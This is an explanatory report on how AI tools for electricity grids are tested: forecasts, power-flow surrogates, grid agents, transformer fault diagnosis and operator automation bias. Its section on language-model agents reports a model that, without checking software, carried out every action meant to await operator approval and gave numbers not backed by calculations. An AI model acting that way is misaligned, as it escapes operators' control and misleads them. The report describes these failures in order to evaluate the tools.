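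Before each forecast, engineers can at least have software check whether the current inputs are within the range the proof covers, and use the conventional calculation if they are not. For the networks of Giraud and colleagues, the cases outside that range would include a summer peak at 103 per cent of nominal load and any hour with a line out of service.

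## Tests on past and simulated grid conditions

No proof covers every case a forecasting model will encounter, so engineers also test models on cases with known outcomes. They test demand forecasts with a back-test, which runs the model on past data not used in its training. Real overloads are too rare for back-testing, so researchers mostly simulate them with a power-flow program, the conventional software that calculates flows and voltages from a grid's layout, generation and demand.

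### Back-testing a demand forecast

A back-test should give the model only the information a forecaster would have had when making the forecast. Shuffling the hours at random before dividing them into training and test data breaks this rule. Demand at 4 p.m. is close to demand at 3 p.m. and 5 p.m., so the model would have trained on hours next to nearly every test hour and could score well by estimating the values between them. Engineers can prevent this by splitting the data by time. For example, they might train a model on data from 2021 to 2023, adjust its settings on 2024, and test it once on 2025.

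A back-test can still include future information in its inputs. Suppose a utility issues a forecast at 10 a.m. for demand at 6 p.m. the next day. It can't use demand from 24 hours before the target time, because that won't be known until eight hours after the forecast is issued. Recorded temperatures cause a similar problem. The utility will have only a weather forecast when it predicts demand, so a back-test on recorded temperatures leaves out weather forecast errors, which can be large in a storm.

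Testers also need to compare the model's error with that of a simple baseline, such as demand at the same hour a week earlier, or the forecast the utility already uses. If the new model's average error is 3 per cent and the baseline's is 3.2 per cent, the model has removed a sixteenth of the error. That improvement may be too small to justify using a tool whose failures are harder to understand.

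*Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) describes forecasting at Dominion Energy, whose territory includes the large cluster of data centres in Northern Virginia. Its software tries a range of statistical and machine-learning models and keeps the one that is most accurate on data outside the training set. This is sensible, but the chosen model's score will overstate its accuracy, because even among 20 equally good models, one will score best by luck. Engineers need a further period of data, not used in the selection, to measure its accuracy. Rapid growth in data centres adds another difficulty, because a back-test on earlier years tests the model on a different mix of customers.

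### How a good average hides a dangerous miss

In the earlier example of a town on two 100 MW lines, the grid breaches the N-1 rule once demand passes 100 MW. Suppose model A is wrong by 1.5 MW in ordinary hours but forecasts 9 MW too low in the 20 hours of highest demand in the year. Model B is wrong by 2.5 MW in ordinary hours and forecasts 3 MW too low in those 20 hours. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, A's average error is 1.52 MW and B's is 2.50 MW, so A looks better by this measure.

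On an evening when demand reaches 102 MW, A forecasts 93 MW and the planner sees nothing unusual. B forecasts 99 MW, which is also too low but is above the 95 per cent threshold for the "potentially harmful" label, so the planner has a reason to look more closely. Engineers should score the 20 peak hours separately because they are only 0.2 per cent of the year and barely affect the average.

Tests should also separate forecasts that are too high from those that are too low, because the dangerous error is usually a low forecast for demand but a high one for a line's rating, the amount of power it can carry. *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM* (2025) tests forecasts of line ratings, which vary with the weather. One model's ratings were too high, so the day-ahead plan put more power on some lines than they could carry. Of the forecasting methods compared,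 this model led to the largest real-time corrections. Planning with the low end of a predicted range avoided these risky schedules.

Averaging over an area can also hide errors. If one substation draws 10 MW more than forecast and its neighbour 10 MW less, the forecast for the zone is exactly right, but the line to the first substation may be overloaded. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) warns that these local errors are a growing risk because electrification and small-scale generation are spreading unevenly.

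### Creating overloads to test on

To test an overload model, researchers take a computer model of a grid, vary the demand, remove one or more pieces of equipment, and run a power-flow program to get the correct answers. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) did this for a neural network that IBM developed with the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec and others to imitate the power-flow program. They point out that many data sets contain only conditions in which generation has been arranged to respect every limit, so a model trained on them gets few examples of a stressed grid. They therefore set the generation for the intact grid and then removed equipment without readjusting the generation.

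Overloads were rare in one dataset for a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid, where 1,979 of about 28 million line loadings, or 0.0071 per cent, exceeded the limit.

The procedure also leaves out cases that the conventional program cannot solve. The program solved 176,415 of the 200,000 cases generated for this grid, so the other 12 per cent had no answer for the model to learn from or be scored against. Some probably failed for numerical reasons, but others may have been voltage collapses, which are among the cases that matter most.

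A test should also include grid layouts that were absent from the training data. Claims about "unseen" conditions need to be checked against the data the model was trained on. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) reports a stress test at 120 to 150 per cent of normal demand, but the model had trained on demand from 0 to 200 per cent. Its test on 100 random line outages, without retraining, was a better measure of how the model performs when the grid changes.

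A harder test is to evaluate a model on a grid it wasn't trained on. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) trained models on nine local distribution grids and tested them on a tenth, repeating this until each grid had been the test grid. The models did worst on the grid whose structure differed most from the others.

### What recent screening tests found

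Puech and colleagues trained GENCO on 140,000 cases from the synthetic Texas grid with up to two outages at once. For lines whose true loading was between 100 and 110 per cent of the limit, the average error was 0.4 percentage points. This is accurate enough to recognise most clear overloads, but the model could still miss an overload at 100.2 per cent. The average error does not measure how many overloads the model will miss, so engineers have to choose an alarm threshold, perhaps 98 per cent of the limit, and count the missed overloads and false alarms.

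GENCO remained fairly accurate during outages on a familiar grid. After training on cases with at most two outages, it was still more accurate than the simplified DC calculation on cases with 20. Its performance fell much further in two other tests, both with models trained on a standard 118-bus grid. Puech and colleagues measured the mismatch between the power entering and leaving each bus, which should be zero. The mismatch averaged 0.27 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit similar to the megawatt) under familiar conditions, about 22 MVA near the point of voltage collapse, and 870 MVA on an unfamiliar 500-bus grid. Software can calculate this mismatch without the correct answer, so a utility could use it to reject bad predictions in live use.

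GENCO's speed advantage depends on grid size. Its smallest version was 28 to 29 times as fast as the full conventional calculation on grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses, but only about twice as fast on 500 buses, and slower on 14. Puech and colleagues let the conventional program use many processor cores. They note that earlier comparisons often exaggerated the benefit of neural networks by restricting the conventional program to one core. Their overload results come from a version with 15 times as many parameters as the one in the speed comparison, so a utility should not expect both results from the same model.

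*PhyPro-FM* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on five test grids with 39 to 3,012 buses, using combinations of one or two outages that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for single outages on the largest grid, converted to megawatts at the usual 100 MW per unit. The last column gives the error on the worst line in each case, averaged over all cases.

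| Model | Average voltage error (per unit) | Average line-flow error (MW) | Error on the worst line in each case, averaged (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.0045 | 4.1 | 1,280 |
| GridSFM, from Microsoft | 0.0002 | 17.8 | 2,270 |
| PhyPro-FM, trained on voltages only | 0.00015 | 1.5 | 48 |
| PhyPro-FM, complete | 0.00017 | 0.3 | 5.8 |

GridSFM's voltages were accurate to about 0.02 per cent, but in a typical case its predicted flow on one line was wrong by more than the output of two large power stations. The version of PhyPro-FM with the lower voltage error had worst flow errors eight times as large as the other version's, so voltage error alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

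This happens because some lines have very little impedance. The flow on a line is roughly the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by its reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. If the reactance is 0.0001 per unit, an angle error of 0.001 radians changes the predicted flow by 10 per unit, or 1,000 MW. PhyPro-FM avoids this problem by calculating the flow on such lines from the balance of power at one end.

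The comparison favours PhyPro-FM somewhat, because Yang and colleagues trained the other models on voltage errors alone. PhyPro-FM also receives a few solved examples from the same grid layout each time it makes a prediction. For an outage that has never happened, someone would have to produce those examples with a conventional program. The examples may be unnecessary on large grids, because PhyPro-FM's errors on the 3,012-bus grid were almost the same without them.

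Rahman and Kekatos (2026), in *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, train a model only on the intact grid. To predict the effect of losing a line, they apply the model repeatedly, adjusting its inputs until the answer fits the grid without that line. On a synthetic Texas grid of 6,717 buses, the method reached an answer for every single-line outage except those of "critical" lines, with errors close to those for the intact grid.

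Few of these measurements show how many events a model missed. One exception is *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026), which reports that a model caught 98 per cent of voltage violations on test grids of 57, 118 and 300 buses, with up to three outages at once. An earlier model caught fewer as the grids grew and the outages became more severe. A catch rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a program that flags every bus catches every violation. *PowerGNN* (2025) combines missed violations and false alarms in one figure. When its predictions were used in contingency analysis, the resulting list of violations agreed with the correct one 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for linear regression. An operator would also want to know how much of the remaining 6.3 per cent was missed violations.

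The GENCO overload test, the PhyPro-FM comparison and the work by Rahman and Kekatos all used test grids. Puech and colleagues also had half-hourly snapshots of Hydro-Québec's real grid from 2024, simplified to about 1,200 buses. They found that their simulated conditions varied about as widely as the real ones. The snapshots came from the utility's state estimator, so they include any errors the estimator made.

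### Checking the model with a power-flow program

Fast models are most useful where there are too many cases to calculate. For example, 9,000 contingencies form about 40 million pairs, and a control room cannot run the full calculation for all of them every few minutes. A learned model could rank the pairs by severity and pass the worst few thousand to the power-flow program. The same design works for remedies. AI proposes a change to the grid, and the power-flow program calculates what would happen.

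The second step catches two kinds of mistake. If the model ranks a harmless pair as dangerous, the full calculation shows that it is harmless. If the model proposes switching one line to relieve another, and this would overload a third, the calculation shows the overload before anyone makes the switch.

But the power-flow program never checks a dangerous pair that the model ranked too low. With a catch rate of 98 per cent, four out of every 200 dangerous cases would go unchecked, however accurate the second step is. A utility can look for these misses by running the power-flow program on a random sample of the rejected pairs, but this works poorly when misses are rare. If one rejected pair in 10,000 is dangerous, the 40 million rejected pairs would include about 4,000 dangerous ones, yet a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any.

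A model that misses some contingencies is still an improvement when it screens pairs of outages that nobody calculates today. It would be worse than current practice for screening the ordinary N-1 list, because control rooms already calculate every contingency on it.

The learned model and the power-flow program can also share an error. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review from China Southern Power Grid's research institute, warns that wrong connections between equipment or an omitted constraint can carry through the simulation into the final report. If the grid model shows a switch as closed when it is open, the learned model and the power-flow program will probably produce the same wrong flows.

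Puech and colleagues tested something similar in state estimation by giving the software incorrect electrical properties for the lines. The conventional estimator began to reject valid measurements because they no longer matched its model of the grid. GENCO relies less strictly on those properties, and its accuracy improved relative to the conventional estimator's as the errors grew. To catch an error in the grid model, engineers need evidence from outside it, such as a measured flow or a crew's report of a switch position.

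### Language-model agents

Some researchers have used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, for the first step. Such an agent turns a request in ordinary language into calls to other software. Language models can produce convincing numbers with no calculation behind them, so *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should report a number only if a trusted program calculated it and the result passed an explicit check. The paper's agent for contingency problems fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3 per cent. The second figure overstates the agent's success in the 22 cases that still had violations, because a grid with even one overload is outside its limits.

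Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, divide the work among several agents:

1. One agent reads the grid model and lists the overloads, voltage violations and disconnected buses.
2. A language model plans a remedy. It tries switching first, then batteries, and cuts demand only as a last resort.
3. Another agent applies the plan to a sandbox, which is a separate copy of the grid model, and runs a power-flow program.
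4. A validation agent accepts the result if the violations have gone and no new ones have appeared. Otherwise it returns the copy to its earlier state, a step known as rollback, and asks for a new plan.

The paper tests how well this approach clears violations, including several at once, on standard networks such as 30-bus and 69-bus systems, and describes the work as exploratory. Rollback protects the real grid only because the trial takes place on a copy. If an operator carries out a bad plan and relays trip more lines, nobody can restore the earlier state with a command. The three listed kinds of violation also do not include a breach of the N-1 rule, so a remedy could clear every present overload and still leave the grid unable to survive its next failure. The validation step would therefore need a full contingency analysis as well.

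A power-flow program also cannot check whether it has been given the right problem to solve. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that studies the effects of connecting new equipment to the grid. In 50 test scenarios, the agent selected the right tool 84 per cent of the time.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) examined such mistakes more closely in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. They built a control-room assistant around a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, meaning a computer model fed with measurements. The language model may only choose among nine approved tools and fill in their settings. Separate software checks each request, limits the number of steps, and inserts the calculated numbers into the answer. For three of the tools, including the simulation of line outages, this software waits for the operator's approval.

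The assistant was tested five times on each of 118 tasks written for it, ranging from data queries to deliberate attacks. It succeeded in 93.7 per cent of the 590 runs and never broke any of the four rules that the checking software enforces. In a separate comparison without that software, the same language model carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for approval, and only 39 per cent of its answers had numbers that the calculations supported.

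The numbers in the failures were genuine, but in five runs the assistant fetched the wrong series, such as forecast generation instead of forecast demand, and in others it used the wrong day or hour. The answer names its source and time, so an attentive operator could notice these errors. Three requests to simulate the loss of two lines went forward for approval with only one line in them. The approval step held them as designed, but an operator who did not notice the missing line would have received a correct result for the simpler case of losing one line.

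The tasks came from templates, and only 87 of the 118 had distinct wording. All 12 multi-step tasks used the same sequence of two tools. The results are therefore better evidence about the checking software, which treats every request the same way, than about how the assistant would handle operators' real questions.

The grid model is also very simple, with only 35 buses. It divides the measured national demand equally among 20 loads, as if every district used the same amount. The assistant can therefore report the calculated flow on a line correctly even when the flow on the real line is very different.

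Work on full-size grids is at an earlier stage. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) report that an agent at the French transmission company RTE completed N-1 studies on grids of realistic size in preliminary tests. They have not yet measured how often it succeeds. Their software filters the results before passing them to the language model, because a full study produces more output than the model can process. This filter could also hide a violation, although users can still request the detailed results.

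### What simulation cannot show

Like contingency analysis, most of these tests leave out what happens between one steady condition and the next. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Israel's grid operator, gives an example. When one of a line's three conductors has a fault to ground, breakers often disconnect that conductor briefly and then reconnect it. Usually nothing else happens, but in rare cases the disturbance during the interruption overloads a distant line or transformer, and the overload persists after the faulted line is restored. A steady-state calculation that starts with the line restored would not show this overload.

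Researchers use a simplified model of the disturbance to search for faults that ordinary contingency analysis leaves out, concentrating the computing effort on those most likely to cause a lasting overload. Engineers can then study these faults in a detailed simulation. As with any screening step, if the simplified model underestimates a fault, engineers may never simulate it in detail.

Simulated outages are also grouped differently from real ones. Puech and colleagues removed equipment at random from across the grid, even when they removed 20 items at once. A windstorm brings down lines that are close together and often serve the same customers. Good results on 20 scattered outages may therefore be a poor guide to performance on five neighbouring ones. Researchers also choose the proportion of dangerous cases in a simulated data set, so the share of alarms that are correct in the test does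 not carry over to a real grid where dangerous cases are more or less common.

Simulations also leave out the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes. In the Greek tests, a program took the operator's place and approved the assistant's proposals automatically. The tests showed that the software waits for approval, but they did not check whether a person would notice a missing line or a wrong date. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test that next with human operators in a simulated control room.

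## Field tests of equipment-failure predictions

Researchers can simulate overloads, but they have to test predictions of equipment failure on real equipment, where the right answer often stays unknown.

The measurements depend on the equipment. For transformers, engineers mainly analyse the oil. For cables, they look at age, insulation type, past faults and load, and sometimes apply a higher voltage than normal to find weak spots. For circuit breakers, they measure how quickly the contacts open, because slow opening can mean dried grease or a worn latch. A breaker may remain closed for years, so a defect can stay hidden until the breaker has to clear a fault.

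### How engineers read gases in transformer oil

Large transformers usually contain oil that insulates and cools the windings. Heat and electrical discharges break the oil's molecules into gases, which dissolve in the oil. In dissolved gas analysis, a laboratory measures the concentrations of these gases in an oil sample in parts per million (ppm). Online monitors attached to the transformer measure them continuously.

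Different transformer faults produce different mixtures of gases in the oil. *A Review of Faults Detectable by Gas-in-Oil Analysis in Transformers* (Duval, 2002) compared gas readings with the damage engineers found when they opened the equipment.

| Fault | Typical gases | Damage found on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak discharges in gas bubbles | Mostly hydrogen, with some methane | Waxy deposits |
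| Sparks and small arcs | Hydrogen and acetylene | Carbon tracks, pinholes in the paper insulation |
| Powerful arcs | Acetylene with more ethylene | Melted copper, badly damaged windings |
| Hot spot below 300 °C | Methane with little ethylene | Browned paper |
| Hot spot from 300 to 700 °C | Methane and ethylene | Carbonised paper |
| Hot spot above 700 °C | Mostly ethylene | Burnt metal in the core, bad contacts |

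Conventional rules compare the gases with one another. The Duval Triangle, for example, uses the relative amounts of methane, ethylene and acetylene:

share of ethylene = 100 × ethylene / (methane + ethylene + acetylene),

and likewise for the other two. In one of Duval's cases, the oil contained 200 ppm of methane, 308 of ethylene and 8 of acetylene, which gives shares of 39, 60 and 2 per cent. More than 50 per cent ethylene with less than 15 per cent acetylene indicates a hot spot above 700 °C, and the inspection did find overheated leads.

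The triangle has no zone for a healthy transformer. Readings of 2, 3 and 0 ppm give almost the same shares as the overheated leads, although such small amounts may not indicate a fault. Engineers therefore need to establish that the gas levels are abnormal before using the triangle to name a fault. Das and Grisaru (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Limits*, explain that the usual limits come from large collections of samples. A common limit for hydrogen, 75 to 100 ppm, is the level that about 90 per cent of the population stays below. If the other tenth all raised alarms, the utility in the earlier example, with 10,000 transformers, would have 1,000 alarms for 50 failures a year.

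Interpreting a gas reading also depends on which compartment the oil came from. A tap changer, the switch that adjusts a transformer's voltage ratio, typically adds 1 to 4 ppm of acetylene to its oil each time it interrupts current. After 100 normal operations, that oil could contain 100 to 400 ppm, whereas Das and Grisaru suggest a first alarm at 5 ppm for transformers in general. Software that lacks the sample's location could misclassify normal switching as arcing.

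Duval notes that weak or moderate sparking may produce too little gas to measure, and that acoustic and electrical sensors detect it earlier. Gas measurements also do not show a fault's exact location. Learn Oil Analysis, an educational website, says a severe discharge would probably destroy a transformer if it were in a winding but might do little harm in a bolt.

### What a learned classifier adds

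Ratio rules have sharp boundaries, so a small change in one gas can change the diagnosis. A learned classifier can use all the gases at once, along with the transformer's age and load, and set its boundaries from past cases. *Dissolved Gas Analysis-Based Power Transformer Fault Diagnosis Using Random Forest* tested this approach on 589 records for which field evidence had confirmed the fault. The best model identified the fault correctly in 83.76 per cent of the records held back for testing. The same preprint cites a 2019 comparison on 201 field cases, in which a learned method was right 89 per cent of the time, the Duval Triangle 79 per cent, and an older set of ratios 59 per cent.

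These results support using a classifier to identify the type of a fault already known to exist. But the 589 records covered six types of fault and no healthy transformers, so the test could not measure false alarms.

A higher score can be weaker evidence that a classifier diagnoses equipment correctly. In *Multiclass Fault Diagnosis in Power Transformers Using Dissolved Gas Analysis*, Adekunle, Fofana and colleagues (2025) used 1,702 gas records from the company Rio Tinto in Quebec, covering 2010 to 2024. They labelled the records with four conventional ratio schemes and trained classifiers to predict each scheme's labels. The best classifiers scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Because each label was itself calculated from the gases, these scores show that the classifiers had learned the schemes, but not that the schemes or the classifiers diagnosed the transformers correctly.

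Adekunle and colleagues then applied their best type of classifier to 50 transformers in service, some more than 80 years old. The four versions, each trained on a different scheme, had all scored nearly perfectly, but they disagreed about most of these transformers. The version trained on the scheme from CIGRÉ, an international association of grid engineers, diagnosed overheating faults in 93 per cent of them, while the other three did so in 33, 29 and 28 per cent. Not all of these percentages are possible with 50 transformers, so some units apparently received no diagnosis.

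Adekunle and colleagues consider the CIGRÉ version useful as an early warning, partly because only 26 per cent of the transformers met a benchmark for interfacial tension, which falls as oil deteriorates. However, deteriorated oil does not prove that a transformer has a hot spot, and 90 per cent of the units passed a test of the oil's electrical strength. Opening a few of the transformers on which the schemes disagreed would have been a better way to choose between the schemes.

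Distribution shift affects these classifiers too. Mahmoodiyan, in *Feature-Weighted MMD-CORAL for Domain Adaptation in Power Transformer Fault Diagnosis*, notes that gas-analysis models often perform worse on data from different operating or environmental conditions. A utility therefore needs test results from its own fleet.

### Why the right answer is hard to establish

Acting on an alarm destroys some of the evidence about whether it was correct. Suppose a model flags 100 transformers and the utility replaces 60 of them. Of the 40 left in service, 8 fail. The number of correct alarms could be anywhere from 8, if none of the replaced units would have failed, to 68, if all of them would have. The failure records alone cannot narrow this range. Applying the 20 per cent failure rate of the remaining 40 to the whole group would probably underestimate the number of correct alarms, because engineers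 tend to replace the worst units first.

*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) reports that Con Edison, the city's electricity company, replaced transformers "at any sign of impending trouble". The company's records therefore could not show which of the replaced units would have failed. If engineers count these units as survivors, a model may learn that transformers with alarming readings are safe.

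Several remedies help, each with a different part of the problem.

In a blind prospective test, engineers store the predictions before the test period begins and score them when it ends, so no information about the outcome can leak into the model. They can do this in shadow mode, which means running the model on live data without acting on its output. The existing maintenance programme will still remove some units before they fail.

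**Inspection of removed units.** Opening a replaced transformer shows whether it had the predicted defect. The inspector should not know what the model predicted, because knowing this could influence their judgement of ambiguous damage. Finding a defect supports the alarm but does not show whether or when the transformer would have failed.

**Random inspection of unflagged units.** Inspecting only flagged equipment does not find the defects that the predictions missed. Inspecting a random sample of the rest can find some, but the sample has to be large, because finding no defects in *n* units shows only that the defect rate is probably below about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Cheap tests such as oil sampling are therefore the most practical.

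An untreated comparison group, made up of flagged units that are left alone, shows what happens without intervention. Leaving a unit alone is reasonable for a cable with several backups, but hardly for a large transformer that could catch fire. Rudin and colleagues used such a comparison to evaluate Con Edison's high-voltage cable tests, which deliberately make weak spots fail at a convenient time. Cables given the direct-current test did no better than untested cables that the company had rated equally weak. After Con Edison introduced an alternating-current test and refined it, the tested cables did better than the untested ones. The company had not assigned cables to the groups at random, so other differences could explain part of the result.

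### The New York cable and manhole tests

In the late 1990s, Con Edison's engineers suspected that their old records could help predict failures. The company began working with Columbia University in 2004 to test this idea. One project ranked manholes, which give access to the low-voltage cables under the streets. When cable insulation breaks down, a manhole can smoke, catch fire or explode.

The researchers first tried to predict these events about 60 days ahead, as Con Edison's experts had suggested. They found this almost impossible because insulation can take months or years to break down, so they changed the period to one year.

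Researchers ran a blind test on 27,212 manholes in the Bronx. They ranked the manholes by predicted risk of a serious event in 2009, using a database with incomplete records for 2008 and none for later years. Eighteen manholes had a serious event in 2009, and 8 of them were in the top 10 per cent of the list (2,721 manholes).

A random list of the same length would have included about two of the 18 events, and would have included eight or more less than once in 5,000 tries. The ranking therefore clearly contained useful information, but 18 events are too few to measure how much precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of events in the top 10 per cent of the list runs from about 22 to 69 per cent. The next 10 per cent included only two events, about what chance would produce, and the other eight were further down. Even in the top group, only one manhole in 340 had a serious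 event. The ranking is good enough to decide which manholes to inspect first, but not to justify an expensive repair without an inspection.

*Reactive point processes* (2015) reports a later test on 5,000 manholes, using events from 2010. A new method that updated its ranking daily gave significantly higher ranks to the manholes that had events than a standard survival model did. The test left out the 1,000 manholes that the project's existing long-term model ranked as most vulnerable, so it does not show whether the new method would improve the top of the list.

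The other main project ranked more than 1,000 feeders, the high-voltage cables that carry power from substations to the neighbourhood networks. From July 2008, the system produced a new model every four hours. In 2008, more than 60 per cent of failures occurred on the 15 per cent of feeders ranked as most vulnerable, up from less than 30 per cent in 2005. Fewer than 1 per cent occurred on the quarter ranked as safest. On a day with three failures, roughly two would therefore be among the 150 or so highest-ranked feeders, and the other 148 or so would keep working. During outages, Con Edison showed its control-room operators the ranking beside calculations of which further failure would do the most damage, so that they could concentrate on feeders that were both likely to fail and important.

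Rudin and colleagues found that cleaning the data mattered more than the choice of learning method. Con Edison's cable records came from its accounting department, and at first only about half of them matched a known manhole. After corrections the share rose to about three-quarters, but about 5 per cent of the matched cables were too long to be real. Staff had written "service box" in at least 38 ways. The official incident-type codes were a poor guide to how serious an incident was, so the researchers used the free text in the dispatchers' notes instead.

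Some errors made the models look better than they were. Inconsistent time stamps made some consequences of a failure appear to have happened before it. The models learned to recognise these consequences and made perfect "predictions" from information that would not be available in real use. Repairs caused a similar problem, because crews often installed more neutral cables after a serious event. A large number of these cables was therefore a sign of a past event rather than a coming one, so the researchers excluded them from the model.

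*A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (2010) states that Con Edison was using the rankings to help prioritise repairs. It is harder to establish whether they prevented failures. Across the city's underground networks, 32 per cent of summer network-days in 2009 passed without a feeder failure, compared with 20 per cent in 2002. But Con Edison had been carrying out other preventive work throughout those years, and the feeder prediction system had been running for only about one year. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the other work. *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011) explains that the company's programmes also included replacing manhole covers with vented ones, which let gas escape and make explosions less likely. A highly ranked manhole with a new cover might therefore have no explosion even if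 its cables were as vulnerable as the ranking indicated.

### Recent evidence from utilities and vendors

To judge a failure-prediction tool, a utility needs the number of units, the length of the test, and the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and missed failures. The recent transformer studies provide only some of these. Adekunle and colleagues describe the fleet and the period but do not compare their predictions with later failures. The random-forest preprint includes confirmed faults but no healthy fleet. Neither provides a count of real events over a known period in a known population, as the Bronx test did for Con Edison.

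Vendors' claims are often even less informative. iFactory's *Predictive Maintenance for Transformers* (2026) advertises software that forecasts faults 6 to 12 months in advance. Transformers Magazine's *From data to meaning* summarises an article from the manufacturer Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen about an AI-supported system said to improve accuracy and reduce false alarms. Neither claim includes the total number of failures or alarms. Suppose a vendor reports 20 correct predictions. If the fleet had 25 failures and the software raised 40 alarms, it caught 80 per cent of failures and half its alarms were right. If there were 100 failures and 2,000 alarms, it caught 20 per cent of failures and 1 per cent of its alarms were right.

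Smaller utilities are especially dependent on such figures. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), observes that they often buy finished products, have less freedom to experiment, and lack the bargaining power to have them adjusted. Good results on large transformers may not help these utilities either. In 2022, EPRI's *Assessment of Dissolved Gas Analysis for Network Transformers* noted that utilities had limited experience with gas analysis on distribution transformers, the smaller units closer to customers.

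False alarms are a familiar problem even without machine learning. Das and Grisaru, one of whom works for a monitoring company, describe online gas monitors that produce so many alarms that engineers stop trusting them. They recommend comparing each transformer with its own normal behaviour, measured over at least 30 to 90 days. They would set its upper limit at the level that 90 per cent of its normal readings stay below. A healthy transformer with hourly readings would still exceed this limit two or three times a day, so they suggest raising an alarm only when the gas level has stayed above it for 7 to 14 days and is also rising. Some faults develop faster than that, and Das and Grisaru stress that gas monitors do not replace protective relays.

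### From an alarm to an outage

After an alarm, Das and Grisaru recommend confirming the online reading with a properly taken laboratory sample before the utility reduces the transformer's load, plans an outage or replaces the unit. The two measurements can differ by more than 20 to 30 per cent for a single gas, so a monitor reading of 120 ppm followed by a laboratory result of 90 ppm does not necessarily mean the gas level has fallen. Engineers should also consider the transformer's history, load, temperature and recent maintenance.

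Das and Grisaru list alarms without a defined response as a cause of confusion, but they do not say who may override an alarm. The table shows one possible arrangement, based on the usual division of authority between engineers and the control room.

| Step | What it contributes | Who decides, and who may override |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat oil sample | Shows whether the first reading was an error | The monitoring engineer orders it; nobody may close the alarm before the result arrives |
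| Second measurement, such as an electrical or acoustic test | Provides evidence the model did not have | The transformer engineer chooses the test and may lower the alarm level if the result is normal |
| Engineer's review | Identifies the likely fault and its urgency | A senior transformer engineer may overrule the model in either direction, with written reasons |
| Reduced loading | Slows some faults and allows time for repair | The operator gives the order; the reliability coordinator may overrule the operator |
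| Outage | Allows internal inspection, repair or replacement | The operator or reliability coordinator may postpone a planned outage if the grid cannot spare the unit; the operator may disconnect it at once in an emergency |

This arrangement separates deciding whether the grid can spare a transformer from deciding whether the transformer is healthy. If control-room staff postpone an outage because the grid can't spare the transformer that week, the alarm should stay open, with a new date and a named engineer responsible for it.

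The review also has to identify the type of fault, because reducing the load does not help with every type. The heat produced in a winding is proportional to the square of the current, so cutting the current to 70 per cent roughly halves the heat. That may slow the damage at an overheated connection, but it does much less for damp insulation, which is still exposed to the full voltage.

Damp insulation probably caused the fire at North Hyde substation in west London on 20 March 2025. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, describes a warning that was not acted on for years. In July 2018, oil samples showed elevated moisture in one of the transformer's bushings, the insulated connections that carry current through the tank wall. Under guidance from the transformer's owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, such a reading meant "an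 imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". The guidance also called for the transformer to stay out of service until the company had replaced the bushing or taken other measures to reduce the risk (Watt-Logic, 2025).

National Grid recorded the reading but did not act on it. It missed another chance in 2022, when it postponed basic maintenance on the transformer. The bushing eventually failed and started a fire, which led to the shutdown of the other two transformers. The substation lost all supply, 71,655 customers lost power, and Heathrow Airport closed.

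The warning did not involve machine learning, and one case cannot show how often such readings lead to failure. The case does show why predictions can be hard to score. The fire came six years and eight months after the reading, so a test that counted only failures within a year would have recorded the 2018 warning as a false alarm.

It also shows that a good prediction doesn't help if nobody has to act on it. NESO found no effective control that would have alerted National Grid to the missing action, and recommended regular reviews of unresolved problems. The energy regulator, Ofgem (2025), opened an investigation and announced an independent audit of the company's critical equipment. After the audit, in March 2026, Ofgem asked National Grid to track postponed work, explain why it had deferred oil sampling on bushings, and clarify its guidance on what engineers should do with the results.

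## Experiments with control-room operators

At North Hyde, nobody acted on a correct warning. Many plans for AI in control rooms depend on people handling the opposite case, by noticing when the software is wrong. Psychologists have tested how well people do this since the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, and found that they miss many errors. The few studies involving grid control rooms have examined speed, workload, trust and situation awareness, but not the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch.

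### Automation bias and loss of situation awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students and a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The instruments were always accurate, but the aid sometimes made mistakes. When it failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

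Psychologists call it an error of omission when a control-room operator overlooks an overload because no alarm sounded, and an error of commission when the operator follows a false recommendation to cut off customers even though the meters show normal flows.

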